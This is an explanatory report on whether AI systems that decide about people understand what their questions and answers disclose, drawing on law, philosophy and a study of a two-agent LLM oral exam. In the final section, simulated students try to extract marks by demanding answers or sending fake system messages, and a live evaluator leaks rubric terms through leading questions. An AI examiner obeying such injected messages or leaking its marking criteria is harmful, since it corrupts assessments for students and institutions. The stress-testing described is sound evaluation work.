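# Do AI systems that make decisions about people understand the information they disclose?

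## What a deciding AI system can give away, and why it matters

AI systems now take part in decisions about people that lenders, teachers and recruiters used to make alone. The Euronews article *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the uses that European Union law treats as "high-risk". Some of these systems return only a score. Others run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. These systems can question an applicant, answer objections and haggle over a price, and in doing so they reveal things about how they decide. It is an open question whether such a system understands what the person has learned from it, how the person will act on that information, and whether that way of deciding will still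 work afterwards.

Suppose an AI examiner asks an economics student why a cap on rents tends to cause a shortage of flats. The marking scheme gives one point for saying that more people look for flats at the lower rent, and another for saying that landlords offer fewer. The student makes only the first point. The examiner then asks whether landlords would still let as many flats once the rent falls. The student says they would let fewer, and the examiner awards the second point. This exchange is invented, but chat-based exams offer real ones for comparison. A human examiner might ask the same question deliberately and then give less credit for an answer that needed help. If the AI examiner gives full credit, the second point no longer distinguishes students who knew about supply from those who picked up on the hint.

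In this report, the *decider* is the AI system that makes or shapes a decision, and the *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. *Decision information* is anything about how the decider reaches its result that the subject could use. A *disclosure* is any passing on of decision information, and it is a *leak* if the decider's instructions or purpose ruled it out. The question about landlords is a leak unless the exam's designers wanted the examiner to give prompts.

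Deciders hold several kinds of decision information. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What the subject can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria: what counts | An interviewing system scores answers for "initiative" | Tell stories about initiative, true or not |
| Weights: how much each thing counts | A CV screener counts experience twice as heavily as a degree | Put effort, or padding, where it pays most |
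| Thresholds: where the result flips | A lender's system refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income | Pay debts down to 39%, or move some into a spouse's name |
| Running verdict: how things stand so far | An examiner remarks that the answer is nearly complete | Keep adding points, or stop while ahead |
| Reservation price: the worst price at which a buyer or seller would still agree | A shop's chatbot may go as low as €80 | Offer €80 and wait |

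One sentence can disclose more than one of these. The question about landlords reveals a criterion (supply matters) and a running verdict (the answer so far is incomplete). A system can also disclose information without stating it. If an interviewing system moves on after strong answers and digs after weak ones, an attentive candidate can track how well they are doing.

### How a language model comes to hold this information

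A conventional credit-scoring program stores its weights and cut-off in code or a table of numbers, and the applicant sees only what the lender chooses to print. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The sequence is called the context, and anything in it can influence each pick.

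Information reaches the system most directly through the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the subject normally does not see. A marking scheme or a price floor often has to go there, because a general-purpose model has no other way of knowing it. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many organisations use such off-the-shelf models for hiring, though they note that business secrecy makes good figures hard to get. The conversation then adds the applicant's file, the answers so far and any scores the system has noted. Many models also write out reasoning before they reply. This reasoning can include a draft verdict in plain words, and the operator's interface determines whether the subject sees it.

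Training is the remaining source, and it leaves no text to point to. A model may favour long answers, or a certain kind of employer on a CV, although nobody asked it to. The criteria an operator wrote down and the rule the model in fact follows can therefore differ. Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate plainly had more of the qualifications in the job advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and the researchers found that many models fell short of 95%. That is a fairly small gap, on résumés made to have a clear right answer, but it means that a model can repeat its written criteria accurately and still misdescribe its decisions. (Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.)

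Developers can train a model to keep its system prompt confidential, which makes it less likely to output revealing words. But the secret text can still affect the output, and some tasks need it to. An AI examiner can use a marking scheme to choose its next question only if the scheme affects the choice, and the question then reveals something about the scheme. An operator can avoid part of this problem by leaving the secret out of the context. For example, a sales system could check each offer against its minimum price in a separate program that returns only "accept" or "refuse". The model then can't state the minimum because it isn't in the context, although a customer could still find it by raising a low offer step by step.

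### What a disclosure is worth

How much a disclosure matters depends on what the subject does next. Write b₀ for the subject's belief before a message m, bₘ for the belief after it, and a(b) for the action that serves the subject best given belief b. Let U be the decider's payoff, meaning how well the outcome serves the purpose for which an organisation runs the system. The *strategic significance* of the message is the expected difference it makes:

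V(m) = E[U(a(bₘ))] − E[U(a(b₀))]

The first term is what the decider can expect if the subject responds as well as possible to the new belief, and the second is what it could expect if the subject kept acting on the old one. Both terms use the same decision rule. V is zero if the subject already knew the information or cannot use it. The formula is idealised, because real applicants misunderstand messages and do not always find their best response, but it separates the wording of a message from its effect.

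An imaginary lender has 100 applicants, 60 of them creditworthy. It cannot observe creditworthiness, so it uses an observable proxy, such as a healthy bank balance on the day of the application. Of the creditworthy applicants, 54 meet the proxy, as do 4 of the other 40. Each loan to a creditworthy applicant earns 1, and each loan to anyone else loses 5. Lending to everyone who meets the proxy therefore earns 54 − (4 × 5) = 34.

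Now suppose the decider tells applicants that it uses their bank balance as a proxy. The 6 creditworthy people who had fallen short on it move some savings and qualify. Another 18 uncreditworthy people qualify by borrowing from a relative for a week. The total falls from 34 to 60 − (22 × 5) = −50, so V = −50 − 34 = −84.

Suppose instead that newcomers can meet the lender's criterion only by becoming creditworthy, for example by clearing old debts and keeping them cleared. The numbers before disclosure are the same. After disclosure, the 6 creditworthy applicants qualify, 10 of the others become creditworthy and qualify too, and the 4 who wrongly qualified before still do. The total is 70 − (4 × 5) = 50, so V = +16.

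Both results come from the expression V = 6 + r − 5g, where r is the number of applicants who reform and g is the number who merely imitate. If no one reforms, two imitators are enough to make V negative. The values of r and g depend on the applicants and on what the criterion measures, and the decider's description of the criterion may look equally harmless in both cases.

A decider that never discussed its criteria would score zero each time, avoiding the loss of 84 but also giving up the gain of 16. A crude keyword filter could do the same, so a good record of keeping secrets is not by itself evidence of understanding. Foresight would also help after a disclosure. A lender that expected the 18 imitators would stop lending on the basis of the bank balance and earn 0 instead of −50, reducing the loss from the disclosure from 84 to 34.

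### The argument over gaming

Organisations that use automated decision systems often defend secrecy by arguing that people who know the rule will satisfy it without deserving the result. This argument is easy to accept for tax audits and airport screening, but it is also used in milder settings. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that New York City school officials cite it, along with trade secrecy, as a reason for not disclosing how their admissions lottery works.

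The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think the argument applies much less widely than the people who use it claim. They define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that gets people outcomes they do not merit, which excludes becoming more eligible or getting round a mistake in the system. Under this definition, disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only when four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough to manipulate, the disclosure must concern something that subjects can change, the change must be worthwhile for them, and it must make them look better on the proxy without making them more eligible. In the loan example, the bank balance meets all four conditions, but the cleared debts fail the last because clearing them makes the applicant more eligible.

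Gaming therefore mostly threatens weak proxies. A faithful proxy usually has some causal tie to what it stands for, which makes it hard to fake. Even a poor proxy may resist gaming if it rests on traits people cannot alter, such as age, or combines so many variables that an applicant cannot tell what to change. Cofone and Strandburg cite Wang and colleagues, who found that transparency may raise a machine-learning system's predictive power even when gaming takes little effort. But Cofone and Strandburg's notes also describe how Uber drivers organised online to exploit the company's algorithm, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes. The notes also cite Estornell and colleagues, who found that some people misreport even traits that seem fixed.

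The two authors also distrust the motives behind secrecy. The operator of a deciding system may have crude or biased criteria to hide, like those of the CV screener that Amazon developed, which disadvantaged women. And the gaming argument assumes that the listener is the person being assessed, so it gives little reason to withhold information from an auditor. In the formula, the same message can have a large negative V when sent to an applicant and a V near zero when sent to a regulator.

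This reply is persuasive about criteria that a lender or employer publishes in general terms. It is less persuasive about conversational exams and interviews, where Cofone and Strandburg's own four conditions are easy to meet. What a student says is a proxy for what the student knows, and the student can change it with one sentence. The effect of a disclosure also depends heavily on its timing. If the students in the rent example learn a month ahead that the exam will cover supply, many of them will study supply, and high marks will then reflect real knowledge. If they learn it during the exam, they will only have time to repeat it.

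The argument doesn't apply to a reservation price, because learning how low a seller would go doesn't make a buyer more deserving of a discount. Disclosing the price mostly moves money from one side to the other. V measures the result for the decider, so a negative V shows that the disclosure left the decider worse off, not that it was wrong.

### Legal duties to explain

Secrecy is not always lawful. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This applies at least where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation in charge of the data, legally called the controller, must provide this information regardless of what the software understands.

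The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

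The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" rules out a tidy account of some other procedure. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The main purpose of the right is to let people state their view of a decision and contest it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Much the same information would help an applicant who wanted to game the next assessment.

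A controller that claims a trade secret must still hand the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law does not allow a national rule that denies access to trade secrets in every case. But the judgment concerns explanations of decisions already taken, so it does not entitle a candidate to see the marking scheme halfway through an exam. A system that answered questions about its criteria the same way before and after a decision would get one of the two cases wrong.

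Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a second right. Titled *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and applies when an organisation bases a decision on their output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

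Article 86 may have no practical effect until December 2027, even though it formally applies already. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application and does not amend Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so it has formally applied since that date. But the Omnibus postponed the rules in Chapter III that define high-risk systems, and for Annex III they now start on 2 December 2027. A Council of the European Union document on the original proposal notes that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. If the same holds for the adopted text, Article 86 covers no systems until then, and a rejected applicant has to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

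## What would count as understanding a disclosure

People who disagree about whether language models understand anything often mean different things by "understand". *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a framework by Chen and colleagues that separates two kinds of account. On an ability-based account, a machine understands something if it performs well enough on the relevant tasks. On a model-based account, it also needs adequate internal representations, so a machine with excellent test results might still not understand.

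Understanding a disclosure is narrower than understanding language or the world. It has four criteria: content, recipient, consequence and use.

### The four criteria

The AI examiner that asked an economics student whether landlords would still let as many flats at a lower rent can illustrate all four.

*Content* requires the decider to recognize what its message reveals. The examiner's question reveals a criterion and the examiner's verdict so far, even though it doesn't mention the marking scheme. An examiner that treats it as just another question doesn't meet this requirement.

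*Recipient* requires the decider to represent what the person learned from the disclosure. A student who had forgotten about landlords learns something from the examiner's question, while one who covered them clumsily two sentences earlier learns only that the examiner wasn't satisfied. The words are the same in both cases, so a decider can't meet this criterion by inspecting its own message.

*Consequence* requires the system to represent how the person's conduct will change and how that change affects the decision. The student will now take the hint, so the second point loses its value as evidence. An examiner could meet the recipient criterion but fail this one if it correctly represented that the student had just learned about the second point, then awarded the point without accounting for the hint.

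*Use* requires that representation to govern what the decider discloses. For example, the examiner could ask "Would you like to add anything?" instead of asking about landlords, or ask about landlords and give less credit for the reply. It must also do this in cases it wasn't prepared for, and when the sign of V, the strategic significance of the message, flips. In a revision session a week before the exam, the question about landlords is a useful prompt to study supply, and refusing to ask it out of caution would do harm.

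Here, a system *represents* a fact if it has an internal state that varies with the fact and can be wrong about it. The criteria don't mention consciousness, and a system can meet each of them to varying degrees. Some philosophers would object that the criteria leave out what matters most, and others would say that a language model could never meet them.

### Arguments from programs and from form

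Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching one batch of symbols with another. By following the rules, as a computer follows a program, he gives answers that a Chinese speaker would find fluent, but he has no idea what they are about. He also assumed that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, the property of being about something, which thoughts have. He concluded that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that better programming alone could not supply them.

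The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered in the same article that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply don't accept this, because a person can carry out a process without having access to what its states represent.

For deciders, the more important part of the argument is its concession that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A Chinese room that ran an exam could therefore avoid every damaging hint and give every useful one. Searle would hold that it met none of the four criteria in the full sense, since its states are not about students, but he would have no reason to expect it to behave differently from a system that met all of them. No exam transcript could settle whether the room met the criteria in that sense, and an organisation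 that only needs its exams to work can leave the question open.

Bender and Koller (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* by considering what language models learn from. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, that is, between the words and what a speaker wants to do with them. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Because text supplies the forms but not the intents, they argue that such a system has no way to learn the relation between the two.

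Their illustration, retold in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), is an octopus that taps a cable between two islands. The octopus has never seen land, but it learns the patterns in the islanders' small talk well enough to imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it, and the octopus has nothing to connect the new word to. An AI examiner in the octopus's position would have learned that questions about landlords tend to come before sentences about fewer flats. It would not understand that somebody had learned something in between. On this view, a language model could meet the content criterion in a thin sense, by matching the wording of its question to the wording of the marking scheme, but not the other three.

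Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists do about things too small to see. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier with some grasp of physics. They cite experiments by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a model trained on text alone. After examples of only north and east on a grid, the model answered correctly about south and west, so it had apparently learned how the directions relate. Written conversations between teachers and students may likewise contain enough evidence for a model to learn how hints work.

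Companies also train their chatbots on people's ratings of the answers, and many systems now take in images and sound, so few of the AI systems in use to make decisions about people are language models in Bender and Koller's strict sense. Their concern still largely applies to these systems, because a rating gives little information about what a student learned from a question. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply seems to me stronger than this objection about scope, but it shows only that a model could come to represent what a student knows, and whether a particular model does has to be tested.

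### Accounts based on behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people explain one another by taking the "intentional stance". They treat someone as having beliefs and desires, and work out what it would be rational for that person to do. Goldstein and Levinstein group him with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist. Interpretationists hold that beliefs and desires exist to explain behaviour, and that a system has them whenever its behaviour is complex enough and they explain it better than anything else does. On this view, what the system is like inside doesn't directly matter.

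Suppose an exam board can predict which questions an examiner will avoid by assuming that the examiner keeps track of what each student knows and wants the marks to be fair. An interpretationist would then say that the examiner does both. On this account, a language model could meet all four criteria. Use comes first because an observer relies on it to attribute the other three.

The most serious objection is that a slight change in a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, an observation Goldstein and Levinstein credit to Murray Shanahan and others. If an AI examiner withholds the marking scheme from students who write formally but gives it to those who write casually, the examiner is hard to describe as pursuing one goal. In reply, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might count as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a steady goal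 such as pleasing the user might explain the variation.

Both answers have drawbacks. If each conversation is a separate agent, the board can infer little about the next one from good conduct in one exam. And a goal of pleasing the user can explain almost any transcript afterwards, unless someone specifies beforehand what would please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves consider the evidence on stable action inconclusive.

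A much weaker behavioural standard counts a model as believing a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts this standard, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. An examiner could meet it by affirming after every exam that its question was a hint, that the student had learned from it and that the mark had lost its value, even if it went on hinting in the next exam. The standard therefore doesn't test whether a model uses the information it affirms.

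Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot plays a character, or more exactly maintains many possible characters at once. This lets us use words such as "believes" and "deceives" without applying them literally to the model. A model that is good at continuing text can produce the lines of a discreet examiner, and the discretion then belongs to the character. On this reading, the character can meet all four criteria while the model literally meets none.

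A natural reply to the role-play account is that a novelist who writes a convincing examiner has to work out what the examiner would know about the student. If the model's next line depends on what the student has just learned, something in the model is tracking the student, whether the discretion belongs to the model or to the character it plays. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, make a related objection to fictionalism, the view that users only make believe that chatbots speak. They argue that fictionalism can't account for the substantial difference between a language model and a calculator. The role-play account does suggest a test, because a model playing an examiner should stay discreet while the conversation supports the role, but might stop when a student claims to be a colleague checking the marking scheme.

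### Accounts based on internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a model believes. Economists find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every internal state of a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model and propose four conditions that an internal state should satisfy to count as one. The conditions would apply as follows to an examiner's supposed belief that a student now knows that supply earns a mark.

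- Accuracy: the state is right in clear cases, for instance just after the examiner has told the student so.
- Coherence: it survives rewording and basic logic, so a model that holds "the student knows this" does not also hold "the student doesn't know this".
- Uniformity: the model encodes it in the same way across subjects, whether the topic is rents or photosynthesis.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text, so altering the state alters the output in a fitting way.

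This last condition is weaker than the criterion of use for disclosures. It requires the state to help produce the output in the way a belief would, but it does not require the examiner to adapt when a hint becomes helpful instead of harmful.

A state has to meet all four conditions because it could easily meet any one of them by accident. In a list of well-known facts, truth is correlated with many other properties, such as being easy to check online, so a classifier trained to detect truth may detect one of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has states that meet all four conditions, so on their account a language model could turn out to meet the criteria for understanding a disclosure.

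Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about representation. They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for it: their internal states carry information about the world, help to cause their outputs, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection, namely training. By that argument, models could understand a disclosure's content and recipient, and probably its consequence. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether models act stably enough to have goals, and that doubt applies to use.

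Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. Training fixes a model's parameters, and a conversation doesn't alter them. They answer that the model's activations, its temporary internal states, do change during a conversation. Activations are the right thing to examine in deciders, because what a student knows also changes during the conversation. If the student says "I was just coming to landlords", a good examiner should revise its estimate of how much the question gave away.

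*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a further difficulty. Even if models have representational states, those states are beliefs only if being false makes them defective. A state that tracks what a student in a transcript is likely to write next would be working perfectly if it predicted a confident answer from a student who was only repeating the hint. The recipient criterion requires a state that would be mistaken in that case.

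Some deciders could meet the recipient criterion more simply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which keep records in ordinary language and use them to plan. Under a form of functionalism associated with David Lewis, a belief is whatever plays the role that common sense gives to beliefs, and these records are designed to play that role. An AI examiner that noted "student prompted on supply" and consulted the note before marking would qualify almost directly. A stricter functionalist might still deny that it qualifies, because its internal workings are so unlike those of a human mind.

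### Telling people things and letting them slip

Much of the philosophy of communication concerns speakers who mean to tell someone something. Williams and Bayne summarise the account that Paul Grice published in 1957. A speaker who asserts something has three intentions:

1. that the hearer come to believe it;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention;
3. that the hearer believe it partly because of that recognition.

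An examiner that says "You get a mark for mentioning landlords" could fit this description, if it has intentions. But when it asks whether landlords would let as many flats, it might not intend the student to conclude anything about marks.

Williams and Bayne set out four reasons philosophers have given for thinking that chatbots cannot assert anything: chatbots don't understand their sentences, they lack beliefs and intentions, they don't model the minds of their hearers, and the norms of assertion don't bind them. Butlin and Viebahn develop the point about norms, arguing that only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert. Others must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests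 that losing credibility could damage.

Williams and Bayne reply that most of these objections show only that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. A toddler who replies "zoo!" when asked about their day comes close to asserting something, despite a shaky grasp of words and of other minds. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and put chatbots in the same category, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. They describe language models' ability to reason about people's minds as brittle at best, but allow that models may be sensitive to what an audience knows and needs.

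So on their view, a language model could partly meet the content and recipient criteria. Grice's analysis doesn't cover the other two. For him, a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, but can mean something without foreseeing what the hearer will do with it.

A different proposal attributes the assertion to whoever deploys the system. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department runs a system that issues traffic fines and implicitly endorses its messages. Similarly, a lender could be the real author of its chatbot's statements. The proposal works badly for leaks, because the operator hasn't endorsed them and the system may not have intended them.

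*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that a speaker's beliefs and intentions may not affect how hearers gain knowledge from a message. For example, an airport loudspeaker announcement can inform passengers of a gate change even if a computer made it. An AI system that makes decisions about people can therefore disclose something without asserting it, so a theory of assertion covers only some of what the system has to understand.

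The sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* covers the remainder. He separated the information people give, mainly by saying things, from the information they give off, which others infer from conduct that seems revealing. An examiner gives information when it describes the marking scheme, and gives off information through its choice of follow-up questions or the warmth of its praise. It does both with the landlords question, which is openly about flats but whose timing reveals a gap in the answer.

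People often manage the information they give off, and sometimes fake it. The content criterion partly concerns whether a language model does the same. An instruction such as "never reveal the marking scheme" most obviously applies to information given. An AI examiner could follow it literally, truthfully report that it had never described the scheme, and still let each student work out the scheme from its follow-up questions.

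### Why a single leak or refusal proves little

A leak doesn't by itself show that the system didn't know what it was doing, because what a system outputs depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive just as they help one that aims to tell the truth, although the two will produce very different text. An AI examiner may represent exactly what its question will disclose and ask it anyway, perhaps because its developers trained it to help people and the student is struggling. Keller and Eisenmann draw a similar lesson from studies of models' internal states, which indicate that a model can represent whether a statement is true and still output the wrong answer.

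A system can leak information in this way and still meet the criterion of use, provided the representation has some influence and other aims outweigh it. The examiner would stop hinting if the stakes for fairness rose far enough. In another system, the same representation might have no influence, so no change in the stakes would affect its questions. That system fails the criterion, even if it can accurately describe the damage afterwards.

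Discretion doesn't by itself show that a system understands the information it withholds, because a crude keyword filter can withhold information too. A model can learn a rule much more flexible than such a filter, as an experiment on a related problem illustrates.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and rewording the sentences made little difference. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. This looks like a grasp of what assertion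 requires of a speaker.

The researchers then asked each model two separate questions: what a speaker in a given state of knowledge would be likely to say, and which states a speaker who had said the odd sentence might be in. A model that judged the sentence by reasoning about the speaker should give matching answers, but most did not. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the states in which they had predicted the speaker would never say the sentence, depending on the model family. The written reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore more than 89% of the time, which suggests that they were recalling a known puzzle and applying what they had read about it.

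Zheng and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. Even so, models that apparently didn't base their judgements on the speaker's state of mind still judged correctly after both rewording and a change of context. A decider's discretion could persist through the same changes and still come from a rule about what examiners do.

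### Evidence that would separate the cases

A decider may leak or withhold information, and may do either with or without understanding, so there are four cases to tell apart. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes a useful standard for the related problem of whether language models can explain human choices. Researchers should credit a model with the strongest claim their evidence supports and nothing more, and the evidence has to rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result. For disclosures, the weaker systems are one that doesn't notice what it gives away and one that follows a rule.

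What a decider discloses is determined by how it represents the effects of disclosing and by its priorities, including those it gets from training and instructions. Observing one output cannot reveal the representation, because many combinations of representation and priorities lead to the same output. An experimenter has to hold one of the two steady while changing the other, or change the facts that the representation is supposed to track. The table gives the results to expect from the AI examiner in four idealised cases.

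| Case | The operator ranks fair marks above helpfulness | The conversation turns out to be a revision session | A student asks which sentences they could delete without losing marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks without understanding | Stops describing the scheme, still asks leading questions | Gives hints, as it does everywhere | Answers, even after the new ranking |
| Leaks with understanding | Stops asking leading questions too | Gives hints | Answers, but stops after the new ranking |
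| Withholds by rule | No change | Refuses to hint | Answers, because the rule doesn't cover it |
| Withholds with understanding | No change | Gives hints | Declines during an exam, answers during revision |

Changing the priorities separates the two systems that leak. An examiner that knows what its questions give away should change them when told only that fairness comes first, without the operator having to list every kind of hint. The revision session separates the two systems that withhold, because it reverses the sign of V. The experimenter must not announce that hints are now welcome, since a rule-follower could obey that too. The examiner has to infer that hints are welcome from facts such as a student's remark that the exam is next week, and its instructions must leave it free to act on that inference.

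Another useful comparison keeps the question fixed and varies what the student already knows. An examiner that meets the recipient criterion should mark down a prompted answer only if the prompt supplied the point. Experimenters can also adapt Zheng and colleagues' method by asking the model what a student would infer from a particular question, then checking separately whether the questions it chooses are consistent with its answer.

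The value of these tests is easy to put in numbers. By Bayes' rule, a result e changes the odds between understanding and rule-following by the ratio

P(e | understands) / P(e | follows a rule).

Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner with understanding refuses to give hints in 90% of real exams and a rule-follower refuses in 95%. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the examiner understands by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so it is very slight evidence against understanding. Suppose also that the examiner with understanding gives a hint in 80% of revision sessions and the rule-follower in 10%. One hint in revision then multiplies the odds by 8, which supports understanding more than a hundred further refusals in real exams would.

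The sceptic can always suppose a longer rule, with a clause for revision sessions and another for students who already know the material. Each surprising success makes this less plausible, because the rule must cover more combinations of who knows what and what follows from it. A rule that covered them all would depend on the student's knowledge and the effects of each message in the way the criteria require. An interpretationist would then have no reason not to call this understanding. Herrmann and Levinstein would still want to find the state inside the model that carries this information, change it so that the student appears to have known about landlords all along, and see whether the examiner marks the answer differently.

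## Disclosures observed in AI examiners and interviewers

A real exam at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran into much the same problem as the hypothetical economics exam with the question about landlords. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe how they built and tested the exam. They report that a review after the end of term suggested it had given too much credit for prompted answers.

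### An exam with a hidden evaluator

Oral exams let an examiner follow up on an unclear answer, but they take up a lot of staff time. Challen and Zilles replaced the examiner with two AI agents that test the student through a typed conversation, at a cost of about 27 cents per attempt. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The *evaluator* has the rubric (the marking criteria) and the reference answers, and the student never sees its messages. The *interviewer* talks to the student. It receives the conversation, the public description of the exam and short guidance from the evaluator, such as "ask the student to elaborate". After each message from the student, the evaluator checks the conversation against the rubric, updates its record of which criteria the student has met, and writes new guidance. Challen and Zilles withheld the rubric from the interviewer partly for security, so that it couldn't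 leak the rubric to the student.

The rubric gives less credit for answers that needed hints. One part of the exam concerned the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human through text alone. A student who describes this set-up after a general question about the test's structure meets the first criterion. A student meets it only partially if the interviewer has to ask who takes part, and gets no credit for adding nothing to what the interviewer supplied. Because the evaluator's instructions stated that a hint makes an answer worth less, they already covered much of what the consequence criterion requires.

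Before any student used the exam, Challen and Zilles tested it on 11 simulated students, each a language model whose prompt set its knowledge and behaviour. Five were honest students of differing ability. The other six knew nothing and tried to get marks anyway, for instance by demanding the answer or sending fake system messages. All of them took an exam on the "Korvath Procedure", an ecology method that Challen and Zilles had invented, because a model playing an ignorant student on a real topic may accidentally show real knowledge.

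All 11 simulated students received the intended grades, and the conversations passed 619 automated checks, some of which searched the interviewer's messages for phrases from the reference material. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Challen and Zilles kept revising the system until it behaved as they wanted. A phrase search would also miss a question like the one about landlords, which reveals a criterion without quoting it.

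### The same model on a second reading

In spring 2026, students in an 11-person course on AI literacy completed 41 voluntary attempts that didn't count towards their course grades. Nobody reviewed the transcripts during the term. Afterwards, Challen and Zilles gave them to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, with the rubric but not the original grades. The live evaluator had given the top grade, E for "excellent", to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded (a technical failure left one ungraded), whereas Claude Fable 5 gave it to 2.

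Challen and Zilles also had GPT-5.2 re-grade the finished transcripts to check whether the result was due to Claude Fable 5 grading more strictly than GPT-5.2.

| Graders compared | Same grade | Same or one grade apart |
|---|---|---|
| Live evaluator and Claude Fable 5 | 35% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.2, both reading finished transcripts | 65% | 39 of 40 attempts |
| Challen and Zilles themselves, on ten transcripts | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

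GPT-5.2 agreed with its own live grades only about a third of the time, and with the other company's model about twice as often. The difference came mostly from how the model graded. The live evaluator based its final grade on a record it had built turn by turn, while the later gradings used the whole conversation at once. Challen and Zilles conclude that the live evaluator didn't sufficiently discount answers prompted by detailed follow-up questions. One possible reason is that once the record lists a criterion as met, little in it draws attention to the question that came just before the answer.

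Challen and Zilles state that their audit shows systematic disagreement between AI graders but not which of them is right, so these figures don't establish that the live grades were wrong. The live grades fell within the range of the two human graders, at the lenient end, and the humans also disagreed about how much credit to give for prompted knowledge. Claude Fable 5's main stated reasons for lowering grades were the rule about hints and the rarity of the top grade, which has nothing to do with disclosure.

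A further simulated student provides clearer evidence, because here the designers had decided the right result beforehand. After the audit, they added a student who knows everything but volunteers nothing and gives one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should get at most an S, for "satisfactory". The deployed system gave it an E, with every criterion met. The leak happened in stages:

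1. The student gave terse answers that left criteria open.
2. The evaluator tried to fill the gaps and put terms from the reference answers into its guidance.
3. The interviewer followed the guidance, so its questions supplied part of the answer.
4. The evaluator credited the student as if the student had volunteered the point.

When a model re-graded the same conversation from the full transcript, it lowered the grade to N ("needs improvement"). The original tests had missed the problem because their only terse student also didn't know the material, so further probing could not have produced a good answer.

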